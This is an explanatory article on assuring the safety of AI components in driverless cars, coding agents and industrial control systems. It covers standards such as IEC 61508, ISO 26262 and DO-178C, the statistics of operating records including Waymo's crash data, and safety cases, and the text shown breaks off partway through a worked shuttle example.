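# Assuring the safety of AI built into vehicles, software and critical infrastructure

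## From chatbots to components of larger systems

Safety assurance means giving justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have done this for decades on aircraft, railways, cars and chemical plants, and they wrote most of the rules for machinery and hand-written software. Companies now build artificial intelligence into the same kinds of system. An AI component is a trained model that does one job inside a larger system, such as recognising pedestrians in a camera image or proposing a change to a program. Nobody has settled how to assure systems with such components. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026), the report of a specialist workshop, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

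Most people know AI as a chatbot, which produces text that a person reads before deciding what to do. A wrong answer about a train time does harm only if someone acts on it, and that person can check the timetable first. In a driverless car, a pedestrian detector sends a list of objects and their positions to the path-planning software many times a second, and the car steers and brakes in response without anyone reading the list. *The Safety of Autonomy*, a paper from the University of York, treats this transfer of decisions from people to machines as the basic safety problem. A passenger gives the car a loose goal, such as driving from York to London, and the machine fills in the details on the way. Human drivers used to make those decisions using an understanding of the world built up since childhood, which the machine lacks.

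### On the road, in software and in the control room

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, without a human driver, in stated conditions. Those conditions (roads, weather, speeds and so on) make up its operational design domain. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels:

- Level 0: the human drives, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking.
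- Level 1: the car controls either steering or speed.
- Level 2: the car controls both, and the driver must watch the road throughout.
- Level 3: the car drives itself in some conditions, but a human must take over on request.
- Level 4: the car needs no human inside its operational design domain.
- Level 5: the car can drive itself wherever a person could.

A Level 4 car has to supply its own fallback, the action a system takes when its AI component fails or is unsure. The car usually pulls over. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs Level 4 cars. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data reported by Hubbard in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

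In software, the AI component is often a coding agent, an AI system that uses tools to write, change or run software with limited human direction. A programmer describes a fault, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and submits the change. If a colleague reads the change before customers get it, the agent is fairly similar to a chatbot. If the agent can release the change itself, or if changes arrive faster than anyone can read them, it is more like the AI in a car, because its changes can take effect without anyone checking them.

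Power stations, waterworks and factories run on operational technology, the computers and controllers that operate physical processes. An AI component in a control room may forecast demand, flag an odd pressure reading or suggest which flights to delay, and a human operator decides. One reason for keeping AI in an advisory role is that the current edition of IEC 61508, the main industrial safety standard, dates from 2010 and does not permit AI, according to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Advice can still do harm when an operator facing thirty alarms follows it without checking.

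### How engineers assured software before

Many safety engineers distrusted software when programmable controllers arrived, as Lundteigen recounts. Until the 1980s, plants had used simple electromechanical relays to shut equipment down in an emergency. Relay logic was easy to follow, whereas software was opaque, could hide a fault for years and was easy to alter by mistake. There was also no accepted way to develop software for safety-critical uses. The industry responded to these concerns with the standard IEC 61508, first published in 1998.

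The standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Engineers list the hazards, meaning states of the system that can lead to harm. They estimate how often each could arise and how bad the result would be, then decide how much a safety function must reduce that risk. The required reduction determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 allows between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million. SIL 4, which many railway signalling functions must meet, allows between one in 100 million and one in a billion. For functions that act less than once a year, the standard limits failures per demand instead. Lundteigen gives the example of a shutdown function that fails once in 200 demands. If the plant needs it once a year, an event that would otherwise happen every year is expected once every 200 years.

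ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018, adapts this scheme to cars. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes its method in detail. Suppose the hazard is that a car brakes hard on a motorway for no reason. Engineers assign the risk an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (lowest) to D (highest), based on how severe the injuries would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. They then write a safety goal, for instance that the car must not brake hard without an obstacle ahead. They derive functional requirements from the goal, then technical ones, then requirements for each piece of hardware and software.

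Each requirement passes its integrity level to the requirements derived from it. At each step, engineers verify the design by checking that it meets the written requirements from the step before. They then test single units of code, followed by larger parts of the system and finally the whole car. The tests of larger parts and the whole car also help with validation, which means checking that the requirements and the resulting system suit the real use. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 software methods in the standard, from coding rules to test coverage measures, which the standard recommends more strongly at higher integrity levels.

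For aircraft software, the equivalent document is DO-178C. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recounts that the series began in 1982 and that its 1992 revision expanded the set of software levels, which depend on the worst effect that misbehaving software could have on the aircraft. Developers must link each requirement, in both directions, to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it. A line of code with no requirement behind it counts as a defect. Holloway and Graydon also point out that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process to find the hazards and assumes that the system requirements are right. If a requirement is wrong, software that implements it correctly can still pass.

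The levels correspond to the limits that the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives for how often the whole failure may occur in large aeroplanes.

| Worst effect of the failure | Permitted probability per flight hour | DO-178C level | Objectives to satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million or less | B | 69 |
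| Major: significantly smaller safety margins | about 1 in 100,000 or less | C | 62 |
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | about 1 in 1,000 or less | D | 26 |
| None | no limit | E | 0 |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, far longer than any one aircraft will fly. The figure comes from dividing a limit on accidents among the failures that could cause them. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would experience any particular one of these failures about once in 330 years, and at least one of the hundred about once every three years.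 The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, and it generally does not accept a numerical analysis alone as proof that a failure is improbable enough.

The figure applies to the failure, such as losing control of the rudder, and does not measure the software. The FAA explains that exhaustive testing of complex systems is either impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system could be in, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. Developers may instead show that they worked with rigour that matches the severity of the possible failure. ISO 26262 rests on the same principle. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the standard assumes that rigorous development will reduce errors to an acceptable level, rather than focusing on measuring error rates.

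### Why a pedestrian detector does not fit

This method is hard to apply to a pedestrian detector. Developers can measure the detector's error rate on test images in an afternoon, but they cannot carry out many of the steps that are considered rigorous.

The first difficulty is writing a specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) ask in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" An adult on a pavement is easy to describe, but a rule would also have to cover a child in a costume, someone pushing a bicycle, a person lying in the road and a man half hidden behind a van, and exclude statues, posters and reflections in shop windows. People learn such categories partly from examples, which is why developers train a model on labelled images instead of writing rules.

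The images do not make up for the missing rules. A specification covers every input of a certain kind, including those nobody has thought of, while a training set covers only the examples in it. Those examples may not be representative, and they tend to include few dangerous situations because such situations are rare. Training also does not verify the model, because it fits the model to those same images. Partial specifications can close some of the gap. Salay and colleagues suggest the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which would eliminate some false alarms.

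The detector also lacks a trace from requirement to code. An inspector who wants to know where a conventional program handles wheelchair users can look for the lines that do it. The detector's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that training has adjusted together, and no group of them is labelled "wheelchair", so a DO-178C reviewer would have nothing to link to the requirement. Salay and colleagues note that engineers can still use some older methods, such as testing the detector at the boundaries of its input range or deliberately breaking connections inside the network and observing the effect. A code walk-through, in which colleagues read a program together and look for bad logic, needs a substitute, and a rule against using one variable name for two things does not apply to a network.

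Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of the verification and testing in ISO 26262 would still apply without a specification or without a model that people could read. They gave each recommended method a weight of one and each highly recommended method a weight of two, then calculated the share of the total weight that remained. With a readable model but no specification, 50% of verification and 52% of testing remained. With a specification but an unreadable model, 26% of verification and 97% of testing remained. The scores rest on their own judgement of which methods apply, and they measure the share of methods that remain, not the faults each method would have caught. Still, they suggest that a way of looking inside networks would solve only part of the problem, because the missing specification alone rules out about half of the testing.

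Engineers can calculate failure rates for valves and relays because wear causes them to fail more or less at random. If two independent valves each fail once in 1,000 demands, both will fail together about once in a million. The same calculation would be misleading for a detector that misses 1% of the pedestrians in its test images, because its errors in successive images are not independent. At ten images a second, five images in a row show the same person in the same dark coat under the same broken street lamp, so whatever made the detector miss the person in one is probably still there in the next. If the errors were independent, the chance of five misses in a row would be one in 10 billion, and the half-second delay might be tolerable.

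A second copy of the same model would not help, because it would miss the same person. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several parts they had assumed would fail independently. Salay and colleagues recommend using detectors built from different models and training sets, and treating disagreement between them as a warning sign. They doubt that more or better training data alone could ever bring the error rate low enough for the highest integrity levels.

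The 1% figure holds only for images like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use. For example, a detector trained on summer streets might have to detect people in hooded winter coats, or a new kind of scooter might become popular whose riders' height and speed were not represented in the training images. Performance can fall even though the software has not changed and there is no fault for the car's self-tests to find. Salay and colleagues note that even without a shift, the error rate a car experiences may differ from its developers' estimate because the car encounters a finite number of people.

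Lundteigen lists much the same problems from an industrial perspective. An AI system's specification is only implicit in its data. Reviewers cannot check its code in the usual way, it is too complex to verify fully, and its behaviour may be unpredictable if the training data were incomplete. She concludes that the current IEC 61508 rules AI out, but this exclusion may not last. In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, on ways to use AI in safety functions, and work to turn it into a formal standard is under way. The history of the programmable controller makes a change seem plausible, since engineers had raised rather similar complaints about it. The parallel is limited, though, because a controller program has an explicit specification and lines that a person can read, so better development practice could resolve the complaints.

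Others would keep the existing standards and add to them. Radlak (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, proposes adding requirements for data sets and performance measures to the documents that ISO 26262 already calls for. Salay and colleagues would allow machine learning for single components but discourage it for a whole driving system that goes from camera image to steering command in one step, because such a system has no separate parts to check. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026), a preprint, compares the assurance of human organisations, software and AI, and finds that some principles developed for people carry over to AI more directly than they do by way of software. This makes some sense, because neither human drivers nor AI can be assessed by reading source code.

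### Harm with nothing broken

A further gap would exist even if the detector could be traced line by line. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a source of harm that comes from malfunction. This includes a camera that loses power, but not a camera that works perfectly and cannot see a pedestrian against a low sun, or a detector that misses one person in a hundred, exactly as its developers said it would.

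ISO 21448, published in preliminary form in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022, deals with these cases. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means safety when every part works as designed. It covers the limits of sensors and algorithms, including trained models, and foreseeable misuse, such as a driver taking a nap because the steering assistant seems to be working well. Salay and colleagues had asked for broader coverage. They point out that drivers who rely on automation may lose skill and react more slowly when they have to take over, and that this is neither a malfunction nor misuse.

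Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for conditions that could trigger a dangerous limitation, build scenarios around them, and test the whole vehicle in those scenarios and on the road. They cannot easily tell when their list of conditions is complete. The draft of the standard that Salay and Czarnecki examined in 2018 also did not say how to develop the software, so it left the problems of specification and tracing unsolved. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) links the risks that ISO 21448 covers to the complexity of an open environment and to the uncertainty that this complexity brings into the assurance process.

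Safety in this sense is different from reliability and security. Reliability means doing the required job consistently. A robotaxi that won't set off in light rain is unreliable, but it doesn't endanger its passengers by staying parked. Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. A robotaxi that stops as designed whenever its confidence is low can still be unsafe if it blocks the exit of a fire station. Security means protection against deliberate interference. A water pump controller that has run for ten years without a fault is insecure if a stranger can log in to it over the internet.

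Engineers, researchers and regulators disagree about what evidence should replace the old method. Some would trust a measured operating record, such as the number of crashes Waymo's cars have over millions of driverless miles. Others ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, backed by evidence and open to review. Supporters of formal verification want a mathematical proof that the program or model meets its specification for every allowed input. Some engineers would rather not depend on the AI component at all. They rely on fallbacks and on a runtime monitor, a separate, simpler part that checks the component during use and overrides it when it is about to break a limit.

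## The view that a measured operating record justifies trust

An operating record compares the harm a system has done with the amount of work it has done, as in injury crashes per million miles. People who would base trust on such a record argue that assurance exists to prevent harm, and that harm on the road can be counted from vehicle damage, airbag deployments, insurance claims and police reports. In their view, if a fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets, the benefit is real even if nobody can explain the network that steered the cars.

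Counting also avoids the problem of specification. An assessor can count the pedestrians a car hits without formally defining a pedestrian, and the total includes collisions that no engineer foresaw. Existing standards leave some room for such evidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, note that IEC 61508 and the railway standard EN 50129 include "proven in use" arguments. They add that operating evidence becomes more important with machine learning, which rules out most established methods. Smart Cities Dive reported that Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, prefers "consistent data collected over millions of miles" to reactions to a single viral video.

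### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car has the same small chance, p, of a fatal crash in every mile, and that one mile does not affect the next. Its chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)^n. A dangerous car would need a lot of luck to build up a long clean record. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out, the 95% upper limit, is the solution of this equation:

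(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. A car that has driven a million miles without a fatal crash could still have a true rate as high as three fatal crashes per million miles, which is hundreds of times the rate for human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to American roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. The US death rate has since risen, to 1.34 in 2022 according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), which lowers the requirement to about 224 million miles.

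A fleet that drives hundreds of millions of miles will probably have some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles of driving are needed when deaths occur. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, researchers need to observe (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, 5 billion miles give an even chance of demonstrating it, and 11 billion give an 80% chance.

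| What the miles would show with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

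Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before launching a service. A company that has already launched can accumulate the mileage they calculated for injuries, and Waymo has now driven well over 161 million miles without a human driver. Improvements larger than the 20% in the table also take fewer miles to detect. The mileage needed for deaths is still too high for a company to reach.

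### Why testing runs out for aircraft

Aircraft engineers faced this problem earlier, with stricter reliability requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once every 10 billion hours on average. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

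Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would become reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

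The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than it would predict. Independence is also hard to establish for more reliable programs, because a shared failure that occurs once in 10 million hours would be far too frequent for an aircraft but would probably not appear in a century of testing.

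Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after also considering arguments from good engineering practice. They found that combining several kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but that these often still fall orders of magnitude short of the required dependability. They thought society should then choose openly between accepting limited confidence, relaxing the requirement and not using the system.

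Littlewood and Strigini revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to the realism of the simulator and the reliability of the program that checked the results. Some engineers had cited the 1993 paper as proof that no one can demonstrate a failure rate below a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini rejected that reading, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can realistically collect.

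An adequate operating record is easier to build for cars than for aircraft. At 25 miles an hour, the 2013 death rate for human driving equals about one death per 3.7 million hours, roughly 270 times the rate of one per billion hours. A city fleet can accumulate 3.7 million hours, but no fleet could accumulate a billion hours on an aircraft's flight-control software before it carries passengers.

### What earlier evidence adds

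The figure of 275 million miles applies when mileage is the only evidence. Lorenzo Strigini still considered the conclusion right under that condition in a December 2025 mailing-list message, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. But developers always know something about a car before they put it on the road. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a stated degree of belief before the test, and update it as results come in.

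A prior chosen for convenience can contain unjustified optimism, and when failures are rare the result depends heavily on the prior. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor to state only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, and then assume the worst case consistent with it. In this example, the worst case assigns the remaining 10% probability to the car being barely worse than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to detect.

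An assessor who is 90% confident that the car is the good one starts with odds of 9 to 1. The good car would almost certainly have no deaths in 69 million miles, while the bad car would have a 47% chance of none. Driving that far without a death therefore roughly doubles the odds to 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles without a death to reach 95%, far more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

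One death greatly increases the mileage required, because a death is much more likely with the bad car than with the good one. To claim a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles after one fatal crash, the company would need 243 million miles under classical statistics and 3.9 billion under Zhao and colleagues' method, starting from 90% confidence. Their method also can't support a claim of a lower rate than the original goal, however many miles the cars drive without a death.

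This method can make an operating record useful much sooner, but the assessor has to justify the initial 90% with evidence from outside that record. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulation, checks on the development process, and simple backup systems that engineers can verify by older methods.

### What Waymo measured

Crash counts for human drivers and driverless cars need adjustment before they can be compared. US regulators require companies to report any driverless crash that damages property, however slightly, while most figures for human drivers come from police reports. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) describe Waymo's adjustments in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, which covers 7.1 million miles. They took human crashes and mileage from the counties where Waymo's cars operate, and kept only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. They also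 raised the human injury rate, because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

The rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing the number of crashed Waymo vehicles with the number of crashes involving human drivers would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by the same team, covers 56.7 million miles driven to the end of January 2025 and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where the rate was 96% lower for crashes causing injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% lower for those setting off an airbag (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists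 also showed statistically significant reductions, as did single-vehicle crashes and secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier collision. No type showed a significant increase. Serious-injury crashes were also significantly rarer overall, but 56.7 million miles was too few to say much about them by type.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It now weights the human figures toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. The rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle was also 82% lower. The reduction in injury crashes ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

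| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

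Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, which a careful car can do less to prevent if the driver behind is at fault. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent analysis of federal crash reports from every driverless operator, supports this explanation. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, while the ratio for human drivers is one to one.

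Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, a standard confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, but even the upper end is a reduction of about 85%. A few cases could be missing because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it has not obtained the report.

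### What the data can show about deaths

Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck the rider, who died.

At the 2022 national death rate, human drivers would cause between three and four deaths in 271 million miles. With so few expected deaths, Waymo could have learned little even from a perfect record. If there had been no deaths, the 95% upper limit on its death rate would have been 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the human rate in 2013. The two deaths in the record raise that limit to 2.3, so the record cannot show that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers, and it does not suggest that they are more deadly. The comparison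 is only approximate, because the national rate includes freeways and rural roads.

Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately, and includes them in its category for serious injuries. It also points to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the simulator and so are not part of the operating record.

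Anyone who infers a lower death rate from fewer injuries assumes that whatever prevents minor crashes also prevents the worst ones. The fall in serious injuries makes this plausible for Waymo. The inference would fail for a car that avoided nearly all minor crashes but had a rare fault at high speed.

### Objections to the comparison

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and drivers of old cars without automatic braking. Critics would prefer a comparison with a sober, attentive driver in a modern car. Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. It also cites a study of 25 million miles, written by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, in which bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models. Alcohol was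 a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, according to figures in Kalra and Paddock's report. Even if the share were as high for injury crashes, which is probably an overestimate, removing every alcohol-related crash from the benchmark would still leave Waymo's injury rate about 70% lower than the benchmark's.

The choice of benchmark matters much more for minor crashes. For San Francisco, Kusano and colleagues had one human benchmark of 10.5 crashes per million miles, from adjusted police data, and another of 64.9, from sensors in cars that mostly carried ride-hailing passengers. They called the comparison for minor damage inconclusive. Waymo's adjustment for unreported injuries has a smaller effect. Without it, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and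 serious injuries are not adjusted this way, so they probably understate the human rate.

A driverless car on its way to pick someone up has no occupants who could be injured, and Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In this comparison, 28% of crashes involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised their share to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Jang's figures measure how often a crash injures someone, not how often cars crash, so they don't show that Waymo's 82% reduction should be almost halved. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside the car, that airbags deploy whether or not its car is empty, and that crashes in which airbags deployed also fell by 82%.

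Waymo employees wrote most of these studies, which invites suspicion. The company points to peer review, its legal duty to report crashes and the data files it publishes so that others can repeat the work. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, published its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

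The IIHS results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on about 555,000 miles, Collision Repair Mag reported, so it means little. The San Francisco figure is harder to dismiss. Waymo's own figure for the city, a 90% reduction, covers a longer period and counts only crashes with injuries, while IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property. Both figures could be right, and a city official would need to know which crashes each one counts.

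Even IIHS depended on the companies for much of its evidence. Only Waymo published enough mileage to calculate a crash rate, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison for its competitors. IIHS also had to judge from written reports which crashes a person would have reported to the police. It selected 22% of the 736 crashes, according to Carrier Management (2026). The operators write those reports, and Jang found that the reports omit relevant details. In 18% of the crashes where a separate field recorded a fired airbag, the description did not mention the airbag and the crash looked too minor to report. Jang used a language model to read the descriptions, and it identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was.

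Crash counts miss some harms. Waymo excludes collisions that its cars may have helped cause without touching anyone, because police data on human drivers also omit vehicles that made no contact. Its record includes crashes in which another car hits a stationary Waymo, but not any delay a stationary Waymo causes an ambulance, as may have happened when a San Francisco power cut stranded its cars at junctions. The results also cover only ordinary streets, and they reflect the whole service, including the remote staff who advise the cars in confusing situations.

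Waymo uses a safety case, rather than its operating record, to decide whether a car is safe enough to launch, and treats the record as a check afterwards. Kusano and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than the public's cannot by itself establish an absence of unreasonable risk, and that a study of past crashes cannot justify a service that has not started.

### Code changes and power grids

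A software company could keep a similar record for a coding agent by counting the agent's released changes and the outages they cause. If 3,000 changes caused no outages, the 3/n formula would give 95% confidence that fewer than one change in 1,000 causes an outage. A large company might release 3,000 changes in a week.

But the number of code changes an agent makes is a poor measure of its exposure to risk, because correcting a spelling mistake on a help page counts as much as rewriting the code that checks passwords. A company that gives its agent the easy work will get a flattering record. A fair comparison with human programmers would have to weight changes by difficulty and possible damage, much as Waymo weights its benchmark by location. An agent's mistakes may also be related, since it can write the same flawed check into hundreds of programs.

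Harm is also harder to count in software than in driving. A car crash is obvious within seconds, but a security flaw can go unnoticed for years and then expose every customer's data within hours, so a clean record may only mean that no attacker has looked. Companies can count outages and reversed changes within weeks, which makes an operating record much better evidence of everyday reliability than of security.

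For a power grid, the main difficulty is that major blackouts are rare. Suppose an AI component has advised a grid's operators for ten years without one. The upper limit on the blackout rate is then 0.3 a year, or about one every three years, which few people would accept. To show a rate below one in 50 years, the grid would have to run for 150 years without a major blackout. Fifteen grids could accumulate 150 years of operation in a decade, but they differ in equipment and weather, and if they all use the same forecasting model, one heatwave could cause errors in all of them at once. Blackouts also vary greatly in size, so an average from a few quiet years could leave out the one event that does most of the damage.

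Operators could instead count more frequent warning signs, such as bad forecasts, overloaded lines and advice that a person rejected, but they would have to assume that fewer small problems mean fewer disasters. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries in Waymo's record requires a similar assumption. Simulation can help with a component that acts only in emergencies. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system is needed once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of continuous testing could demonstrate even an aircraft's level of reliability. But the simulated emergencies would have to be realistic, and engineers have few real ones to base them on.

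## The view that a reviewed safety case justifies trust

Someone has to decide whether a new system may enter service before it has any operating record. If regulators waited for a record, the first passengers would have to take the risk it was supposed to measure. Supporters of safety cases want the maker to explain in writing beforehand why the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They also want the maker to set out its assumptions and other people to have a chance to challenge them.

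Using an operating record as evidence also takes an argument. Waymo's miles in Phoenix are relevant to a launch in Boston only if the streets, weather and software are similar enough, and someone has to show that they are. A safety case is a natural place to show this and to justify the initial confidence that Zhao and colleagues' method requires.

British nuclear regulators adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York recount this history in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). Regulators had previously told operators which rules to follow. They then began setting goals and left operators to show how they would meet them, because operators knew their plants best and detailed rules often lagged behind the technology. Oil platforms and railways adopted safety cases after fatal accidents in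 the 1980s, and high-rise housing adopted them after 72 people died in the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017.

This freedom is a large part of the appeal of safety cases for AI. If a method in ISO 26262 does not work for a pedestrian detector, the maker can offer other evidence but must explain why that evidence is enough.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test report. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, a test report showing that a detector found every pedestrian in a set of recordings might be evidence for the claim that the detector will find pedestrians on the road. The safety case then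 needs an argument that the recordings are a good enough guide to how the detector will perform on the road.

Suppose a driverless shuttle carries office workers around a business park in daylight and dry weather, at no more than 5 metres a second (11 miles an hour). A trained model searches camera images for pedestrians. A laser scanner in the bumper, which does not use the model, can stop the shuttle if it detects an object ahead. The maker's top claim is that the model detects pedestrians early enough for the shuttle to stop. Four smaller claims support it.

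| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: a report at 20 metres leaves enough room to stop | Brake tests with a full shuttle | The shuttle covers 5 metres while the software reacts and 5 more while braking, so it needs only 10 |
| Data coverage: the images cover the people and conditions on the route | Image counts for 160 combinations (eight kinds of pedestrian, five kinds of light, four degrees of concealment) and two weeks of video from the route | Everyone in the video fits one of the combinations, so the list is probably complete |
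| Test results: the detector reports fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 too late | 3,000 separate test encounters, none of them used in training, with no late reports | By the 3/n formula, 3,000 encounters without a late report give 95% confidence in this limit |
| Monitoring: staff will notice if the detector does worse in service | Trials of the scanner and a written rule for suspending the service | The scanner reacts to any object, so comparing the two logs will reveal people the detector missed |

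A reviewer can find problems here without examining the inside of the neural network. The 20-metre requirement depends on the pedestrian being visible from 20 metres away, but someone could step out from behind a van 8 metres ahead. The maker would have to add a rule that the shuttle slows down beside parked vehicles.

The test result also does not show that the detector is reliable enough to use alone. If 20 people a day walk into the shuttle's path, one late report in 1,000 means an average of one every 50 days. The maker must make a weaker claim about the detector and rely on the scanner to stop the shuttle when the detector is late. The maker also needs evidence that the scanner and the detector do not miss the same people.

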